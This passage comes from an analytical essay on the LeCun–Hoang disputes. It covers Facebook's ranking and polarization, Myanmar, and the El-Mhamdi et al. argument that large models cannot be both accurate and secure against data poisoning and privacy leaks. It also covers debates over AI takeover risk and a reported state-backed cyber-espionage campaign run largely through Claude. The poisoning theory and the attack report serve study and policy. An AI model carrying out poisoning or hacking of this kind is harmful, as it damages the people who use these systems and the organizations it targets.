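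Other features of X make results from it harder to apply to Facebook. X is unusually political, and Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. On average, about a third of the posts these participants viewed were political. Gauthier and colleagues warned that the effects they found depend on the period and on the owner's preferences, and Elon Musk already owned X when they ran their study. A conservative shift on X in 2023 is therefore not evidence of a similar shift on Facebook.

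*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is more directly relevant to Meta because it included Facebook. A browser extension altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, which, for example, promoted constructive posts or added reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. This included a 1.5-point drop in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, about a twentieth of that gap's growth in the United States since 1978. The effect was real but very small, and because each person's feeds changed on all three platforms at once, nobody can say how much of it came from Facebook.

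Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, since it would reach phones and alter what people choose to post. They may be right, but they haven't tested this. The present evidence supports LeCun's doubt that Facebook's feed is the main cause of American polarization, though it doesn't show that the feed contributes nothing.

### Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and expulsion against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had been spreading on Facebook for years. Hao called this the most devastating example of what engagement-driven models can do.

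LeCun replied that when the government started spreading hateful disinformation, Facebook took down the government's fake accounts and hired moderators who spoke Burmese. They could not keep up with the volume, he wrote, so the company built a Burmese–English translation system to let English-speaking moderators help, and software to detect hateful and violent posts in Burmese. He said Facebook had acted quickly once the problem became clear, but "certainly not quickly enough to prevent some bad things from happening".

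It is a real concession from a senior employee, and it agrees with Facebook's admission in 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform "to foment division and incite offline violence". The word "quickly" is harder to accept because, according to Hao, Facebook had played down its role for years before that admission.

LeCun's account also leaves out the recommender, since everything on his list is moderation. In its 2022 report on Myanmar, *The Social Atrocity*, Amnesty International concluded that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that Meta owed them reparations. Facebook's 2018 statement does not settle that charge, because it describes other people misusing the platform, not what the company's own software promoted.

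Hao explained that a detector trained to recognise Holocaust denial can't immediately spot denial of the Rohingya genocide, because it needs at least thousands of examples of each new kind of post. LeCun wrote that Facebook's newest multilingual systems needed much less data. Even so, a ranking system that rewards engagement will show whatever the detectors miss to more people.

Facebook said that AI had flagged about 95% of the hate speech the company removed between July and September 2020. This is its best-known statistic on moderation, but it doesn't measure how much hate speech Facebook missed. If Facebook removed 100 hateful posts and software had found 95 of them first, the figure would be 95% whether 10 or 10,000 others remained on the site.

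No one knows how much Facebook's amplification affected the violence, and it may never be known. The army planned and carried out the killings, and there is no Myanmar without Facebook to compare against. LeCun's description of the repairs and Amnesty's criticism of the ranking can both be right.

### Is misinformation the business model?

In June 2024 a user on X told LeCun that Meta inflamed and misinformed people "as a business model to push engagement". He replied that such statements were "just false". According to Benzinga (2024), he said that the side effects of simple engagement maximisation, such as information bubbles and sensational headlines, had come to light years earlier and that Meta had dealt with them. He said, for example, that the company had completely revamped Facebook's feed in 2017, and he called the user's view a prejudice based on outdated information.

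LeCun has the stronger case against the accusation that Meta sets out to misinform people. Hao did not find that it does, and Facebook spent money on removing false and hateful posts. But Meta sells advertising, and more activity gives it more to sell, so it can earn money from the attention misinformation attracts even if it dislikes misinformation. It is more useful to ask whether the company accepted lower engagement when reducing harm required it.

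Hao's evidence suggests that it often didn't, including after 2017. The task force's "antigrowth" proposals date from mid-2018. Later that year Zuckerberg published a chart showing that posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking Facebook's rules. He proposed to reverse the pattern by showing such posts to fewer people, which is a point in the company's favour. At a congressional hearing in March 2021, Representative Debbie Dingell asked him whether the pattern still held. MIT Technology Review headlined its article on his testimony *Mark Zuckerberg still won't address the root cause of Facebook's misinformation problem* (Ohlheiser, 2021). Hao also reported that employees' pay still depended partly on engagement and growth.

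Bagchi and colleagues' estimate of the effect of the 2020 emergency measures also implies that Meta could substantially reduce the share of untrustworthy news when it wanted to. The effect had faded by March 2021. Some employees said the company withdrew the measures for the sake of growth. Meta may have had other reasons, since filters strict enough for an emergency can also suppress legitimate posts.

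None of this proves that the 2017 overhaul failed, and Meta has changed its feed many times since Hao's sources left. But LeCun offered no data with his claim, and outsiders can't inspect the ranking system to check it.

The commercial value of hostile content is also less certain than Meta's critics tend to assume. Piccardi and colleagues found that the posts they flagged drew no more engagement than moderate political posts, and that hiding them had no significant effect on how long people spent on X. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the alternative feeds raised time on X by about 19 seconds a day but lowered time on Facebook by about 22 seconds. Even a loss that small could matter to Facebook, whose engineers were discarding models because they reduced engagement.

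## The dispute over AI safety, 2022 to 2026

A recommender learns from what users do, and some users are fake or hostile. In 2022, Hoang and seven colleagues extended this concern to large AI models in general. Their paper, *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2022), argued that such models cannot be both highly accurate and secure, and called for a moratorium on deploying and selling them at scale. Over the next few years, LeCun dismissed a different fear, that AI would escape human control. The paper is mostly about leaked secrets and disinformation, so its argument could hold even if LeCun is right about superintelligence.

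### Why large models are hard to secure

Developers of large models need more text than anyone has checked. English Wikipedia contains about 4 billion words. A billion people typing 300 words a day would produce about a million billion words in ten years, roughly a hundred times the number in all the world's books. Social media conversations made up 50% of the training data of PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, while web pages made up 27%, books 13% and Wikipedia 4%.

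The models also have billions or trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The paper argues that the most accurate models memorise much of their training data, so they can repeat private details as well as propaganda. Finally, people complete phrases such as "vaccines are" or "the greatest tennis player of all time is" in many different ways, and a hostile answer can look much like an unusual honest one. Recommenders have the same problems, and they have no substitute for data from users.

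Training moves the parameters in small steps. A direction for the next step is computed from each user's data, and the standard method averages these directions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore studied the simpler task of finding the average of honest users' submissions without knowing which users are honest.

Suppose ten people each submit a number between −1 and 1, and one of them is hostile. Nine submit −1 and one submits 1. If the person who submitted 1 is hostile, the honest average is −1. If one of the others is hostile, the honest average is −7/9, or about −0.78. Any algorithm is given the same ten numbers in both cases and has to return the same answer, so it will be wrong by at least 1/9 in one of them.

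With *N* users, of whom *f* are hostile, the same reasoning gives a worst-case error of at least

$$\frac{f}{N-f}\,\Delta$$

Each user now submits a vector with one number per parameter, and Δ is the greatest length that vector can have. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expected Δ to grow with the square root of the number of parameters. If one user in a thousand is hostile and the model has a trillion parameters, the squared error can reach about a million.

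That error is large because it is a total over a trillion parameters. Spread evenly, it would be 0.001 per parameter, while users' own values are typically around 1. An attacker might do more damage by concentrating the error on a few important parameters. The theorem doesn't show how much the model's behaviour would change in either case.

The argument about privacy uses differential privacy, a standard under which removing one person's data should barely change the result. Formally, the probability of any set of results with that person's data may be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability without it, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give more protection. For *d* parameters, the expected squared error then has a lower bound proportional to

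$$\frac{d\,\Delta^2}{N^2(\log 2d)^4}$$

If Δ² grows in proportion to *d*, the bound becomes *d*²/*N*², ignoring the logarithm. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concluded that an accurate private model must have far fewer parameters than users, which is impossible for a model with trillions of parameters because there are only about 8 billion people.

However, for a model with a trillion parameters, the logarithmic term divides the bound by about 640,000 if the logarithm is natural. There could then be several hundred times as many parameters as users before the bound reached 1. How strict the bound is for a real model depends on the level of privacy and on constants that the theorem does not specify.

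The paper is more convincing on weak uses of differential privacy. Some developers protect each piece of text separately, with ε at 3 or more. If someone repeats a secret in five emails, the simple guarantee for all five at ε = 3 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of $e^{15}$, more than 3 million. Even a strong guarantee for each user can fail, because parents write about their children and employees leak their employers' secrets.

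### From the theorems to real models

The paper surveys mathematical results and reports no attack on a language model. Its theorem on poisoning shows that every algorithm fails on some possible data, but not whether actual users' data resembles the data that causes failure.

The argument also has a gap between averaging and training. Averaging is a simple learning problem, so a method that could solve every learning problem securely would also have to average securely, but a method that works only for language wouldn't have to. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also relied on an earlier proof that feeding a system bad data can do as much harm as tampering directly with its training steps. That proof covers simple models under assumptions that large neural networks don't satisfy. At this point they claim only that secure training is unlikely to be easier than secure averaging, so "impossible" in the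 title is stronger than their argument.

The results still allow secure learning if most users are honest and each supplies plenty of similar data. Developers can also use information from outside the data about whom to trust. El-Mhamdi and colleagues called for ways to certify the people who provide data and for large, secure collections of human judgments, citing Tournesol as an example. Tournesol tries to certify its contributors through its email rule and vouching system. The recommendation favours Hoang's own project, though it follows from the mathematics.

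In the theorems, accuracy means closeness to what honest users would produce on average, not correctness on a mathematical problem. LeCun noted in LeCun and Manyika that developers can run a program or check a proof instead of asking people to rate it. A hostile user can't make a proof checker accept a false proof by voting for it. Models' progress in mathematics therefore doesn't refute the paper or make their answers about vaccines more trustworthy.

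Hoang has continued this line of work. He has been an assistant professor at Télécom Paris, an engineering school, since 2026. According to the school, he studies how malicious actors can poison recommenders and "agentic" AI, systems that carry out tasks for users. A poisoned agent may act on a lie rather than just repeat it, as a chatbot might.

### LeCun's case against the catastrophe

In 2023 LeCun told TIME that there was "certainly no existential risk with current AI systems". He compared the fear of a sudden takeover to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests and put a thousand people on board. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering, and he expected the same of AI. He argued that nobody could say in detail how to make a superintelligent system safe until there was a good design for one.

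TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died during the trial and error that made flying safe. Engineers can study the wreckage after a plane crash, but the people LeCun was answering fear a failure that nobody could correct afterwards. His comparison with aviation holds only if such failures won't happen.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues used aircraft to argue for the opposite policy. They listed aircraft with medicines, food and cars as products of mature industries, where makers must show that a product complies with the rules before selling it. LeCun's analogy supports this policy as well as it supports patience, since airlines don't decide for themselves when a new design is safe enough.

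LeCun also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He said humans have that desire because they evolved as a hierarchical, social species, whereas orangutans are intelligent but lack it. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence and goals are independent, which Hoang had used in his argument about recommenders. If the thesis is right, a capable machine needn't want power for its own sake, but it may still seek power as a means to some other goal or because a person has told it to.

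LeCun proposes hard-wiring objectives into a system so that it can't produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He thought that designing the guardrails would be easier than people feared, because it resembles writing laws. But a recommender already reliably optimises the objective built into it, and Hoang's complaint is that companies chose the wrong one. LeCun later acknowledged that simple engagement maximisation at Facebook had side effects.

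A guardrail could in principle forbid harmful results whatever the main objective is, but the system would have to detect them. Facebook's rule against hate speech depends on detection software that LeCun told TIME was "far from perfect", missing some hate speech and wrongly flagging other posts. Hard-wiring a rule would not correct those errors.

### How the premise about weak models has aged

When the Wall Street Journal asked LeCun in 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot. He said that large language models lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He considered the models less intelligent than a house cat and thought people overrated them because of the models' skill with words.

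The part about reasoning now looks wrong. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The problems were new, which counts against LeCun's statement to Manyika that language models produce nonsense when a question falls outside their training. Models have become much better at mathematics since then.

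LeCun could reply with his distinction between a pure language model, which produces one word after another, and a system that generates many candidate answers and uses a second component to pick the best. He regards the second as a primitive form of search rather than a pure language model. The distinction may be scientifically useful, but it offers little reassurance about safety because companies deploy the whole system.

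LeCun argues that a video contains too many unpredictable details for a model to predict every pixel, and that a machine should instead learn a simplified representation and make predictions within it. Success in mathematics is no evidence either way on whether a language model could learn to handle unfamiliar objects in the physical world. But LeCun could be right about robots and still be wrong about the danger of AI, because a system that can't load a dishwasher may be able to break into a computer network.

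LeCun told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would eventually be as intelligent as humans in every domain, and that people would still be "their boss", much as a professor directs doctoral students. His opponents dispute the assumption that such machines would keep following instructions.

The best argument for the charge of complacency comes from LeCun's own statement to TIME that making superintelligent AI safe was "a complicated engineering problem that we haven't even begun to solve". That position is easier to defend if such systems are decades away than if they are close. The progress since 2023 is a good reason to start earlier than he suggested, although it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

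At the 2026 VivaTech technology fair in Paris, LeCun called language models useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but he saw no path from them to human-level intelligence, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He said that companies that believed otherwise were chasing the same benchmarks and hiring the same engineers, so none could risk trying anything different. That criticism could be right even though he underestimated what the industry's research strategy would achieve.

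### Open models

An open model is one that anyone can download and adapt. LeCun told TIME that such models had been available for years without the mass disinformation, cyberattacks or engineered pathogens that people had predicted. He compared these predictions to the plots of James Bond villains.

The evidence on cyberattacks has since changed. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign that targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. The case makes AI-run cyberattacks harder to dismiss as a film plot, though it doesn't show that open models are the main danger, because Claude is not an open model. At VivaTech LeCun compared such risks with email, which brought spam and scams that people learned to handle.

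LeCun's case for open-source AI is about power. At VivaTech he accused companies such as Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", and he considered it arrogant to think that only a few can be trusted to control AI. He recalled that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had resisted the printing press, which went on to spread literacy and the Enlightenment. The comparison suits open models, which make a technology available much as a press makes books available. It is less helpful for judging recommenders, because a press doesn't select new content for each reader every few seconds.

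LeCun expects AI assistants to control much of what people read and hear. Each will have biases, as newspapers do, and he thinks democracy will be "in big trouble" without a variety of them built on an open model. Hoang has a similar worry about recommenders, which billions of people already use.

LeCun is promoting Project Tapestry through an industry group called the AI Alliance. The project would use federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without pooling their raw data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warned that this doesn't by itself protect privacy, because the finished model can still memorise what it learned. Their poisoning theorem is also most relevant to a model built by contributors from many cultures, since honest contributors will differ widely. Tapestry could reduce the risk by vetting contributors, but someone would then have to decide whom to admit.

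LeCun's support for openness has limits. He told Manyika that as research gets closer to a product, governments or companies might publish less for safety or geopolitical reasons, but that secrecy would slow them down.

### Would rules on applications cover recommenders?

LeCun objects to restrictions on research and open models, but this position is compatible with regulating products. In his posts from autumn 2023, he expected regulators to help push unaligned systems out of use. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* gives a general reason to regulate applications: with a few exceptions, it argues, safety depends on where and how people use a model, so nobody can settle it by examining the model alone.

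Facebook's feed and YouTube's recommendations are applications by any ordinary definition, so a policy of regulating applications but not research would cover them. Their large audiences would make them an obvious place to start. A legal duty to remove illegal posts would improve moderation but might not change how the platforms rank content, so regulators would also need access to what the recommender maximises and to evidence of its effects.

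The impossibility paper's proposals also target deployment. El-Mhamdi and colleagues wanted regulators to presume that a large model breaks the law, for example on data protection, until its developer proves otherwise to an independent agency. Their moratorium would cover the large-scale use and sale of such models, including recommenders that fit their description, but allow research. This is much stricter than anything LeCun has suggested, though both sides distinguish research from use in a similar way. Open models are hard to classify under that distinction, because publishing one is a normal part of research and also lets anyone deploy it.

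If no large model can be both accurate and secure, the agency in the paper's plan could never certify one as fully both. It would have to decide how much accuracy to give up or how much risk to accept, and the theorems don't determine that choice.

### The French commission and LeCun's departure from Meta

LeCun sat on the French government's AI commission while he worked for Meta. Its co-chairs, Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, presented its report to a parliamentary office on 26 March 2024 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 188*, 2024). A counter-report that year criticised conflicts of interest on the commission. It is not established that Hoang supported the counter-report.

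The concern is reasonable, since Meta had a financial interest in how governments treated AI. LeCun had told TIME that working there coloured his opinion "to some extent", but that it also let him see that his colleagues were trying to do the right thing. Expert commissions often need people from industry. A conflict of interest doesn't make their advice wrong, but it is a reason to include enough independent members to challenge them.

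El-Mhamdi and colleagues had raised the same problem about AI research as a whole. They disclosed that Google's approval process had long stalled their own paper because one of them was also affiliated with the company. Hoang now has a corporate role too, on the AI ethics committee of Orange, the French telecoms company.

Since leaving Meta, LeCun has continued to defend open models and reject warnings of catastrophe, which suggests that he wasn't just repeating the company's position. This evidence is only partial, because his new company's bet against language models gives him a different incentive.

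At VivaTech, LeCun explained why he had left Meta. In 2025 Zuckerberg created a unit called TBD Lab to link LeCun's old research laboratory with the team behind Llama, and the laboratory was drawn into short-term work. There was also talk of restricting what researchers could publish. LeCun said he remained on good terms with Zuckerberg.

He also described how Meta decided to release Llama 2 openly. The company's leaders debated it every week. LeCun, who sees openness as a way to stop a few companies from controlling AI, argued hard for release, as did Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. The decision depended on Zuckerberg, who eventually agreed. Meta has since become less open, and French Tech Journal describes Chinese laboratories as the leaders in open models.
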